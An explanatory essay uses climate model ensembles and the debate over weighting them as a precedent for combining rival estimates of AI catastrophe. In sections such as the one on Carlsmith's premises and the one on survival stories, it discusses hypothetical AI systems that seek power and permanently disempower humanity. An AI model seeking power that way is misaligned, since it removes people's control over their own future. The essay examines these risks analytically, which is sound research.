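# Climate model ensembles and model weighting as a precedent for weighing rival models of AI catastrophe

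## Why climate science uses many models at once

A multi-model ensemble is a set of different models that researchers run on the same question and whose results they interpret together. Climate scientists have relied on such ensembles since the 1990s. More than forty institutes have contributed climate models, which give different amounts of warming for the same emissions. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), an international research programme, has these institutes run the same experiments and publish the results side by side. For two decades, climate scientists have argued over whether to count every model equally or give more weight to better or more independent ones, and whether the spread of results measures how uncertain the future is. Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe differ far more widely, and anyone who uses them also has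 to decide how much weight to give each one. Climate scientists have had longer to try out answers, and both their successes and their failures are on record.

### What a climate model computes

A climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into a grid of cells. At each short time step, it solves the equations in each cell that govern how air and water move and how heat and radiation pass between them. Newer versions, called Earth system models, also cover ice, land and, increasingly, the carbon cycle. A model's output is useful for the statistics of the weather, such as average temperatures, typical rainfall and the frequency of heatwaves, but not for predicting the weather on a particular day in 2080.

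Early climate models had cells tens of degrees of latitude across, and the finest now have cells of about a quarter of a degree, according to Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. A quarter of a degree is still about 28 kilometres at the equator, and many clouds are far smaller than that, so the model's equations cannot produce them. Modellers instead add a formula, called a parameterisation, that estimates the combined effect of all the clouds in a cell from its large-scale conditions, such as temperature and humidity. Some parameterisations rest on well-established physics, but Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, point out that those for clouds and turbulence remain much less certain. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007),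 in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, write that in some cases the evidence is circumstantial, and that modellers often pick values "simply because they seem to work".

Clouds reflect sunlight and also trap heat, so if warming changes the clouds, the changed clouds add to the warming or offset some of it. In the late 1980s, a project called FANGIO applied the same change in sea surface temperature to 19 atmospheric models to find out why their results differed. *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, a history of the field by Durack, Taylor and colleagues, reports that the main cause was this cloud feedback.

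Those models differed in their climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It is the usual measure of how strongly a model responds to greenhouse gases. Modellers find it by abruptly doubling or quadrupling the carbon dioxide in a simulation and tracking the temperature as it adjusts. Nobody can do this to the real Earth, so scientists have to infer the planet's sensitivity, now partly from evidence outside the models.

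Two competent groups can project different amounts of warming without either having made a mistake, because each has to choose which processes to include, which grid and numerical method to use, and how to approximate processes too small to compute directly. Tebaldi and Knutti call these choices at least partly subjective. The temperature record constrains the models only loosely. Aerosols, the fine particles that come from sources such as burning coal, cool the planet and have hidden part of the warming from greenhouse gases. A model with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling can therefore match the twentieth century about as well as one with low sensitivity and weak cooling. Knutti (2010), in *The end of model democracy?*, notes that the models of the time did match it with different combinations of the two. The projections of such models diverge once the aerosols clear and carbon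 dioxide keeps rising.

### Emissions, natural variability and structure

The temperature in 2100 is uncertain partly because models disagree and partly because physics can't predict how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Climate scientists deal with the uncertainty about emissions by writing scenarios and running every model on the same ones. According to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), the seven scenarios in the newest set lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 1.5°C to 4.7°C for the previous set. The range is narrower mainly because a century dominated by coal no longer looks plausible. Scientists don't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they depend on economic and political choices whose likelihood is hard to assess.

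Natural variability comes from chaos. If a modeller starts the same model twice with a tiny difference in air temperature, the two simulations soon have different weather. Averaging over decades removes most of this difference, which is why climate projections are possible even though weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. But it doesn't remove all of it. In some models, the Atlantic's circulation swings slowly over several decades, so the ocean's starting state still affects the result long afterwards.

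Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about how to build a model, such as whether the carbon cycle belongs in it or what form the formula for clouds should take. Even with emissions fixed, both this and uncertainty about the numbers put into the model make it hard to know how strongly the climate will respond. For example, the highest of the new scenarios has a central estimate of 3.3°C of warming in 2100, but CMIP warns that warming could exceed 4°C by then under the same scenario.

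### One model many times, or many models

Climate scientists use the word "ensemble" for several different things, and mixing them up causes much confusion. In an initial-condition ensemble, they run one model many times from slightly different starting states, so the spread of the results shows only natural variability as that model simulates it. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, they also use one model but vary the numbers in its formulas, such as those for clouds. Tebaldi and Knutti mention one such ensemble that had on the order of 100,000 simulations.

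Even 100,000 simulations do not cover everything worth covering if they all share the design of one underlying model. Knutti gives the example of a model without a carbon cycle. No run of that model, however wide the range of parameters, will show what happens if warming soils and forests release carbon, because nothing in the model represents that process.

A multi-model ensemble combines models that different groups built differently. These differences are the main reason to use one, because they give at least a partial view of structural uncertainty and a way to check whether a result is an artefact of one design. Perturbed-parameter ensembles complement it by exploring a single model far more systematically than any collection of models can.

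A second reason to use many models comes from weather and seasonal forecasting. If each group makes its simplifications independently, some of their errors should point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. Seasonal forecasts from several models tend to beat those from one, and Tebaldi and Knutti report that an equally weighted average of climate models usually agrees better with observations of the present climate than any single model does. But the argument depends heavily on independence, and many climate models share code or ideas. Katzenberger and colleagues also note that averaging may smooth away extremes or obscure a signal that only a few of the models represent well.

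### From AMIP to CMIP7

Before 1990, modelling groups mostly analysed their own output, and outsiders could not easily compare the results because the groups had run different experiments. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), which began in 1990, gave them a common protocol. Every group ran its atmospheric model with the same sea surface temperatures and sea ice from 1979 to 1988, along with recommended values for sunlight and carbon dioxide. Twenty-seven model configurations took part. Durack and colleagues write that, for many groups, this was the first chance to run their model for more than one simulated year.

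A model with a prescribed ocean cannot simulate climate change, because the ocean takes up much of the heat. CMIP, which by its own account began in 1995, extended the idea to models that compute atmosphere and ocean together. Its first phase collected only control runs, in which nothing pushes the climate to change. The second added runs in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. In the third phase, CMIP3, which took shape in 2003, the models simulated the twentieth century so that researchers could compare them directly with the observed record. They then simulated the twenty-first century under several emissions scenarios. CMIP3 also opened the data to anyone with an internet connection. By 2020 the sixth phase had grown to 322 experiments, compared with one at the start of AMIP.

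The main user of these results is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments. The IPCC is separate from CMIP. In its 2001 report, it often presented the unweighted average of the models as its best guess, usually with the standard deviation between models. The same year, Räisänen and Palmer used 17 models from CMIP's second phase to estimate the probability of exceeding a given amount of warming, which they took to be the fraction of models that exceeded it.

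In January 2010, Knutti, a climate scientist at ETH Zurich, published an essay setting out objections to "model democracy", the practice of giving every model in an ensemble the same weight, or "one model, one vote". He took the essay's title from a remark Vladimir Kattsov had made at an IPCC meeting in 2006. Knutti compared the problem to deciding whether to put up a tent for a garden party. The host has a newspaper forecast, the opinion of the farmer next door and a look at the sky, and few hosts would give the three equal weight. A second newspaper would add little, because all newspapers get their forecasts from the same handful of weather models. If rain would spoil the party and the tent is easy to put up, it may be wise to put it up even when rain is unlikely.

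Knutti thought the case against equal weights was strong in principle, but found that weighting had proved harder than expected, mainly because few of the obvious tests against present-day observations were closely related to a model's projections. Later that month, an IPCC expert meeting in Boulder, Colorado, reached much the same position. Knutti, Abramowitz and colleagues (2010) reported its conclusions in *Good Practice Guidance Paper on Assessing and Combining Multi Model Climate Projections*. They declined to prescribe a method, writing that a simple average was becoming harder to defend as the models grew more varied, but that nobody had found a robust way of assigning weights to replace it.

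CMIP is now in its seventh phase. To take part, a centre must first run a core set of experiments, the "entry card", which includes a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a simulation of the historical period. In May, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues expected more than 30 centres to contribute over five million gigabytes of data (*Guest post*, 2026). Delivery has been slow. The portal for publishing the output was due to open on 11 May but opened on 4 June, according to CMIP's notices to modelling groups (2026), and around the start of September Hausfather described the groups as just getting started on the full simulations. EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) records a seminar on 16 November about results from data already in the archive or on its way. CLIVAR, a research programme on climate variability, has scheduled a three-day workshop in January 2027 to analyse whatever simulations exist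 by then, ahead of what it gives as a March deadline for the next IPCC assessment. So most of what climate scientists know about weighting models still comes from the sixth phase and earlier ones.

### An ensemble of opportunity

Katzenberger and colleagues count more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes available through CMIP. Climate scientists call such a collection an ensemble of opportunity, because it consists of whatever models happen to exist and nobody designed it to represent the possible ones. CMIP contains the models that somebody had the money, staff and interest to build, and some of the newer groups run adapted versions of models that already existed. A polling firm can draw names at random from the electoral roll and use statistical theory to estimate how far its result may be off. Climate scientists can't estimate their error this way, because there is no list of possible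 climate models to draw from.

Sanderson, Knutti and Caldwell (2015), in *A Representative Democracy to Reduce Interdependency in a Multimodel Ensemble*, tested the archive of CMIP's fifth phase and found that its models are not distributed as a random sample would be. Knutti had already given reasons to suspect that the ensemble is too narrow, though he concedes that this is hard to confirm or reject. Most groups submit only the version they consider best, having calibrated it to much the same observations as everyone else, and no group sets out to build a model with extreme behaviour. There may also be social pressure, because when a quantity such as climate sensitivity cannot be measured directly, it is more comfortable to report a value close to those of other groups.

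If 12 of 17 models exceed some level of warming, the Räisänen and Palmer calculation gives a fraction of about 70%. That fraction describes the models, and treating it as a 70% chance for the real Earth requires further assumptions. Those assumptions depend on the answers to three questions. Should every model count equally? If not, should the weights depend on how well a model matches observations, on how little it repeats the others, or on both? And does the spread between the models' results measure the uncertainty about the real climate, or could the truth easily lie outside it?

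## The rival estimates of AI catastrophe and what each one measures

Anyone who wants to combine estimates of AI catastrophe faces the same three questions about weights and spread as climate scientists do, but first has to check whether the estimates concern the same thing. Mostly they don't, whereas CMIP makes sure that climate estimates do.

Published estimates of AI catastrophe differ widely. "P(doom)" is the field's nickname for the probability that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control over its future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01% and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99%. Much of this spread is real disagreement about AI, but people are also estimating different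 events, by different dates and under different assumptions. We can see how much those differences matter only by looking at how people arrived at their numbers.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

One way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is to list the things that would have to happen first and multiply their probabilities. Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable AI system with badly set objectives might try to take power from people and keep it. Carlsmith estimated the probability that this would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

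| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that plan, understand their strategic situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
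| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability, under which the probability that two premises are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The premises don't have to be independent, but each probability has to be conditional on the premises before it, which is difficult to get right. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true. They may also hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, which would make a longer list of premises produce a lower answer. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at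 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, although by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Modest changes to the inputs change the result a lot. When Carlsmith put in low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He considered 5% a lower bound for this kind of catastrophe because it could happen even if one of the premises were false, for example if somebody built such systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had revised. He chose the 65% for the first premise before ChatGPT existed.

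In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start with an argument that AI will destroy humanity, then ask how humanity could survive. The argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these is false, and they describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful systems arrive, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable any system with destructive goals. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, observes that people usually argue in the reverse order, assuming that humanity will continue and then asking what could end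 it.

On this approach, the probability of destruction is the probability that all four survival stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, that probability is about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%. Overlooking a way to survive would make Cappelen and colleagues' estimate too high, whereas overlooking a route to catastrophe would make Carlsmith's too low.

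Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects to how such a chain handles ignorance. He argues that for someone who has no idea how likely each layer of protection is to fail, the probability of doom is higher than it first appears, because of how the layers relate to each other. A simple count shows how this structure can matter. If each of four layers independently has an even chance of failing, all four fail one time in 16. But a later layer only comes into play if the earlier ones have failed, so there are five possible endings, and humanity survives in four of them. Someone who treats the five endings as equally likely would put doom at one in five, though ignorance alone is no reason to prefer either way of counting.

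Grossi adds that two further kinds of uncertainty affect any such estimate. In decision theory, option uncertainty means not knowing what an action, such as a ban on AI research, would lead to. State-space uncertainty means not knowing whether the list of possibilities is complete, which is also a problem for climate models without a carbon cycle.

An estimate can also be presented as a product of several probabilities even if nobody reached it by multiplying them. *The Economics of p(doom)* breaks down the figures of LeCun, Amodei and others into four component probabilities, but the components are the paper's own illustrations, and it warns readers not to attribute them to the people it quotes.

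### Scenarios and networks

Nuclear engineers have long estimated the risk of rare accidents from the failure rates of parts. One of their tools, the fault tree, starts from a disaster and works backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied fault trees to AI that repeatedly improves itself and then seizes control from humanity. It mapped the pathways and the points at which people could intervene, as a foundation for later calculation. The most detailed calculations since then have dealt with a narrower danger, harm from people misusing AI.

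*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method. Analysts choose the scenarios, break each one into quantities that an expert can estimate, and estimate them for a world in which attackers get no help from AI. They then pick indicators of what an AI system can do, for now mainly its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Experts judge how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score. Finally, a computer draws many random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution for the total harm.

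In a companion paper, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one they calculated an expected annual loss in dollars:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

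To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assume that the attacker has to succeed at every step. An AI system that is good at one step will often be good at the next, so it would be a mistake to multiply the probabilities as if the steps were independent. The researchers therefore asked experts to estimate the probability of success at each step, given a benchmark score and success at the previous step.

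Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. A typical question was how likely an attacker would be to succeed at a step of the attack if a certain benchmark task was the hardest the AI system could solve. Each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 best guesses, each with a range and a rationale. A language model playing the roles of several experts supplied the numbers for the remaining scenarios.

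With the best AI systems of October 2025, the estimated loss was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the simulated experts, who answered that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. It also fell partly because the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare, very expensive outcomes that had raised the average. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

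Even with exact numbers, the formula would not give the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that costs $1 trillion, and only the second involves anything close to a catastrophe.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a method for setting the point at which AI has raised a cyber risk beyond what society should tolerate. The method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that feed into it. When new evidence arrives, such as a test of an AI system, the analyst enters it at one node and the probabilities elsewhere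 in the network change accordingly. The paper applies the method to AI-assisted phishing, including realistic messages, personal targeting, automated infrastructure and the defences against them, but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

Murray and colleagues also write their scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two projects differ more in their aims than in their mathematics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by members of both teams that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, compares them. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. Its tables also grow fast as inputs are added, and a node with ten yes-or-no inputs needs 1,024 rows. Scenario models suffer more from incomplete coverage. Murray and colleagues' categories of actors, targets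 and attack types allow 560 combinations, of which they modelled nine. The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods in effect give only a lower bound on the risk.

### Models that forecast dates

Researchers have also built many models of AI progress. These forecast dates, though readers often mistake them for risk models. The "biological anchors" model uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation is needed to train a human-level AI system, then forecasts when somebody will be able to afford it. The AI Futures Model, which its makers have updated during 2026, simulates a feedback loop in which AI does more of the work of AI research and so speeds up further progress. It also forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones, but does not estimate whether a catastrophe will follow.

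Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 review by Wynroe and colleagues in which the median forecast was 2052 for biological anchors, 2064 for an approach based on whole-brain emulation, and later than 3000 for one based on the insights that researchers still need. These models predate most of the recent progress in AI, but they show how widely explicit models can differ even when they forecast the same kind of thing.

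The date when human-level AI arrives is only one of several inputs to an estimate of catastrophe. Carlsmith's first premise, that the systems he considers will be possible by 2070, is partly a forecast of this kind. If he had been certain of it and changed nothing else, his estimate would have risen from 5% to 8%. (Earlier arrival might also leave less time for safety work, which would raise the probabilities of some later premises.) Two people can therefore agree on when human-level AI will arrive and still give probabilities of catastrophe that differ tenfold.

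### Surveys and tournaments

The most frequently quoted estimates are not based on an explicit model. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the results of an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind at the time. The press usually quotes a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which come from 1,321 respondents who were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers, so any single figure for what AI researchers think depends on which average one picks.

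Two other groups, of about 650 people each, got slightly different questions. One was asked only about catastrophes caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. These cannot be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, which the broader question covered. Yet this group's median was 10%, twice that for the broader question, and its mean was 19.4%. Grace and colleagues report that 51% of this group gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% of the group with the broader question. Because people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, this difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median. The last group was asked the broader question with a limit of 100 years, and gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%.

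Nearly all respondents also answered a question in which they assumed that human-level AI will exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Human extinction was the example given for "extremely bad". The median for that category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Assuming that human-level AI exists should, if anything, raise the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the category is at least as broad as extinction and disempowerment. The mean is probably lower because respondents had to spread their probability over five outcomes, which left less for the worst one.

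The choice of whom to ask can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the survey's broader question, with an added parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", to the audience of a Harvard event before it began. The mean answer was 50.5%. People who choose to spend an evening on existential risk are hardly representative of other people, and this audience also answered more than two years after the AI researchers did.

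The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, comes closer to a CMIP experiment because several groups estimated the probability of the same event, that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. It was 3% for experts on AI, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk generally, as Grace and colleagues report. The groups were small, and the 95% interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%. But because every group considered the same event and date, the eightfold gap between AI experts and superforecasters reflects a disagreement about how likely that event is, which is clear for few other gaps between published estimates.

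### Different quantities under one name

CMIP models output the same variables under the same scenario, so a one-degree gap between two of them in 2100 comes from differences between the models, apart from natural variability. Estimates of AI risk are much less comparable.

| Estimate | Event | Time horizon | Conditions assumed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | None; human responses are part of the estimate | About 5% in 2021, over 10% in 2022 |
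| Cappelen and colleagues | AI destroys humanity | A few thousand years | None; a ban on research is one of the ways to survive | Product of four failure probabilities |
| Murray and colleagues | Economic damage from one kind of cyberattack | One year | Attackers have full use of AI with a given benchmark score | Expected loss in dollars |
| Jackson and colleagues | A cyber risk crosses a threshold | Depends on the threshold | Evidence about AI capabilities and defences | Probability |
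| AI Futures Model | AI reaches a milestone | Open | Continued AI research | Date |
| Grace and colleagues, broad question | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | None given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, question with a time limit | The same | 100 years | None given | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| Grace and colleagues, five outcomes | Extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | The long run | Human-level AI exists | Median 5%, mean 9% |
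| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | None given | Medians 3% (AI experts) and 0.38% (superforecasters) |

Estimates can differ widely just because they measure different events. Suppose two people both put existential catastrophe from AI at 12% and think a quarter of such catastrophes would end in extinction. If one is asked about existential catastrophe and the other about extinction, they will answer 12% and 3%, and a reader could mistake this for a fourfold disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports a mean forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus, as of March 2026, of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. It also presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six, with AI contributing 10 points, as if it were also a probability of extinction. But Ord was estimating existential catastrophe,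 which he defines to include any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not people survive.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Carlsmith's 5% covers the 49 years from 2021 to 2070. If the risk were the same every year, it would come to about 8% by 2100 and about 96% over three thousand years. The constant rate is only an illustration, since in Carlsmith's own argument the risk depends on when the relevant AI systems arrive. But it shows why his number can't be compared directly with one from Cappelen and colleagues, who consider the next few thousand years, as Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment*. The broad survey question gave no date, so some respondents may have had their own lifetimes in mind and others the whole future.

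Conditions have a similar effect, most clearly within a single person's estimate. Carlsmith's probabilities give 5% overall. They give 8% if the AI systems he describes become possible, and 25% if people also have strong incentives to build them and safe versions are much harder to build. A journalist could report any of these figures in a headline, though all three express the same set of beliefs.

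The estimates differ most from climate projections in how they treat human choices. CMIP's scenarios keep those choices out of the models, so the uncertainty in the results comes mostly from physics and how modellers represent it. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, however, depend on whether governments and companies react to early accidents, so his 5% combines a view of how AI systems will behave with a view of how well people will cope. Murray and colleagues assume attackers have full access to the AI system, while survey respondents get no instructions and presumably make different assumptions. Two people could both give 2%, one because the technical problem looks easy and the other because they expect governments to step in, and their answers would look like two models in agreement.

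### What a common protocol would have to fix

A protocol for AI risk would have to define an event precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened. Extinction meets this test but leaves out lasting disempowerment, which is much of what Carlsmith and others worry about. Events that meet a lower threshold are easier to observe. California's Senate Bill 53, as Jackson and colleagues note, treats a risk as catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. It would probably be better to define several events of increasing severity than a single one, and to estimate the probability of each by several fixed years. The estimates would also show whether people who disagree about extinction disagree about much smaller disasters.

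Estimators would also need a common assumption about what AI can do. Just as CMIP models simulate a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, estimators could all assume that systems with certain abilities become widely available in a certain year, and then estimate what follows. Murray and colleagues already do something similar when they fix a benchmark score. A shared assumption would separate disagreement about the speed of AI progress from disagreement about its consequences, which a p(doom) without that assumption combines.

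Human responses call for scenarios, such as one in which companies race under the present rules and one in which the major powers agree to slow down. Estimators could then give a probability under each without agreeing on which is more likely. But the use of scenarios carries over from climate modeling only partly. Emissions are an input to a climate model, which calculates how the climate responds, whereas the human response is a large part of what an estimator of AI risk is trying to work out. A scenario in which governments shut down every dangerous system in time leaves nothing to estimate, and one that specifies only that current policies continue leaves open what those policies would do after a disaster. Scenario writers would have to specify the rules and institutions in place at the start and let the estimators judge how well these work.

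Finally, a protocol would have to ask for intermediate results as well as an overall probability. The FANGIO researchers could trace their models' disagreement to clouds because they could look inside the models. A shared list of milestones might help locate disagreements about AI in the same way. If two people both put the chance of a trillion-dollar accident at 15%, but one puts extinction at 5% and the other at 0.1%, they can focus on why their extinction estimates differ. Surveys would also have to use the same wording and answer format, because the mean answers differed so much between versions of one questionnaire.

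Citing climate science as a precedent, Jackson and colleagues recommend that analysts build several risk models with slightly different structural assumptions and compare or average the results. They also suggest that models with very different loss estimates might still rank the same countermeasure first, and that this could matter more for decisions than an accurate total. The approach is practical for a question like next year's ransomware losses, where modelling groups could share a unit of harm and a catalogue of attack steps. They point out that no such catalogue exists yet for loss of control.

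Most rows of the table cannot yet be combined in one ensemble. Forecasts of dates and of cyber losses can inform a link in a chain, but they do not answer the same question as the whole chain, so it would make no sense to weight them alongside it. The tournament groups are comparable with each other. The survey's 100-year question and Carlsmith's estimate could be compared with them after adjustments for disempowerment and for the date, but both adjustments would be guesses.

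## Equal weights: one model, one vote

When several estimates do answer the same question, the simplest way to combine them is to average them. Climate scientists call this "model democracy". It remains in use after two decades of criticism, partly because a plain average is surprisingly hard to improve on. Arithmetic explains part of that difficulty.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose three models have climate sensitivities of 2.5°C, 3.5°C and 4.5°C, and the true value is 3.0°C. Their average is 3.5°C, which is off by 0.5°C, so its squared error is 0.25. The models themselves are off by 0.5°C, 0.5°C and 1.5°C, so their squared errors are 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, or 0.917 on average. The average of the models therefore has a much smaller squared error than the models have on average.

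The same thing happens with any set of numbers. Call a model's value x, the mean of all the models m and the truth t. The model's error has two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives:

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

The next step is to average this over all the models. The distances (x − m) add up to zero, because the models above the mean exactly balance those below it, and (m − t) is the same for every model. The middle term therefore disappears. Rearranging what remains gives:

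squared error of the average = average squared error of the models − average squared distance of the models from their mean

In the example, the models lie 1, 0 and 1 away from their mean, so the last term is 2/3, and 0.25 = 0.917 − 0.667. Since a squared distance can't be negative, the squared error of the mean is never larger than the models' average squared error, and it is smaller whenever the models disagree.

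The climate scientist James Annan (2010) worked through this derivation in a blog post, *why multi model mean is so good*, and was surprised that apparently nobody else in the field knew it. A reader replied that it was in a standard machine-learning textbook. Annan stressed that the result depends little on how good the models are, and pointed out that their mean is also a better estimate of the climate of Mars than the individual models are. The identity holds even if the errors don't cancel. If the true sensitivity were 5.0°C, all three models would be too low and the identity would give 2.25 = 2.917 − 0.667, but the average would be off by 1.5°C and the model at 4.5°C by only 0.5°C.

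The statistician Jonathan Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, shows that the average is also at least as good as the typical model when the measure is absolute error, although the exact identity holds only for squared error. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that when climate researchers report that averaging the models improves on their average accuracy, the result may follow from algebra alone and provide no information about the climate.

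The identity implies that the average beats the best model only if the models' average squared distance from their mean is larger than the gap between their average squared error and the best model's. In the first example both quantities equal 0.667, so the average only ties with the two best models. Winter and Nychka (2009) analysed regional climate models and also concluded that the average can beat the best model only if the models' forecasts differ a lot. So a plain average mainly protects people who can't tell in advance which model is best.

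### How the average performs on real climate

Reichler and Kim (2008) compared 57 models from the first three phases of CMIP with observations, mostly from 1979 to 1999. They used 14 variables, including air temperature, rainfall, wind and sea ice. At each point on the globe, they squared the difference between a model's long-term average and the observed one, and divided the result by how much the observed value varies from year to year. They then averaged over the globe, scaled the results so that the CMIP3 models scored 1 on average for each variable, and averaged each model's 14 scores.

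The equally weighted average of each generation of models usually scored better than any single model in it. The CMIP3 average did nearly as well as a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by feeding observations into a forecasting model. However, modellers had already used observations of the present climate to develop their models, so the test measures how well the average describes today's climate, not how well it predicts a different one.

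The identity guarantees only that the average beats the typical model, so it can't explain why the average beats nearly all of them. Reichler and Kim suggested that the models scatter around the truth and that averaging removes their errors like random noise. Rougier's explanation works even if the models share a bias. Suppose 20 models are all 0.5°C too warm everywhere, and each also has random local errors with a standard deviation of 1°C. Each model's mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Averaging doesn't change the shared bias but divides the variance of the local errors by 20, so the average has a mean squared error of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. It beats all 20 models, although it is also 0.5°C too warm. If the biases were larger than the local errors and differed between models, the least biased models could beat the average.

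It is easier to see errors cancel in a system much simpler than the climate. In *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing*, Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues (2026) trained many small neural networks, differing only in their random wiring, to forecast the same chaotic equations. The networks' errors fell on both sides of the truth, along the direction in which chaos stretches small differences, and partly cancelled. The plain average beat most of the single forecasts, and an average that gave more weight to networks with better test scores did better still. But the researchers could test every network on many forecasts whose outcomes they knew, which nobody can do for the climate of 2100.

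With real climate models, adding more to the average soon brings little improvement. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (2009), Knutti, Furrer and colleagues averaged increasing numbers of CMIP3 models and compared the results with observed surface temperatures. Most of the improvement came from the first five models. Because the models share errors, about half of the typical bias would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality. An average of a few of the best models did better than the average of all 22, although Knutti and colleagues picked those models using the same temperature data they then used to score them.

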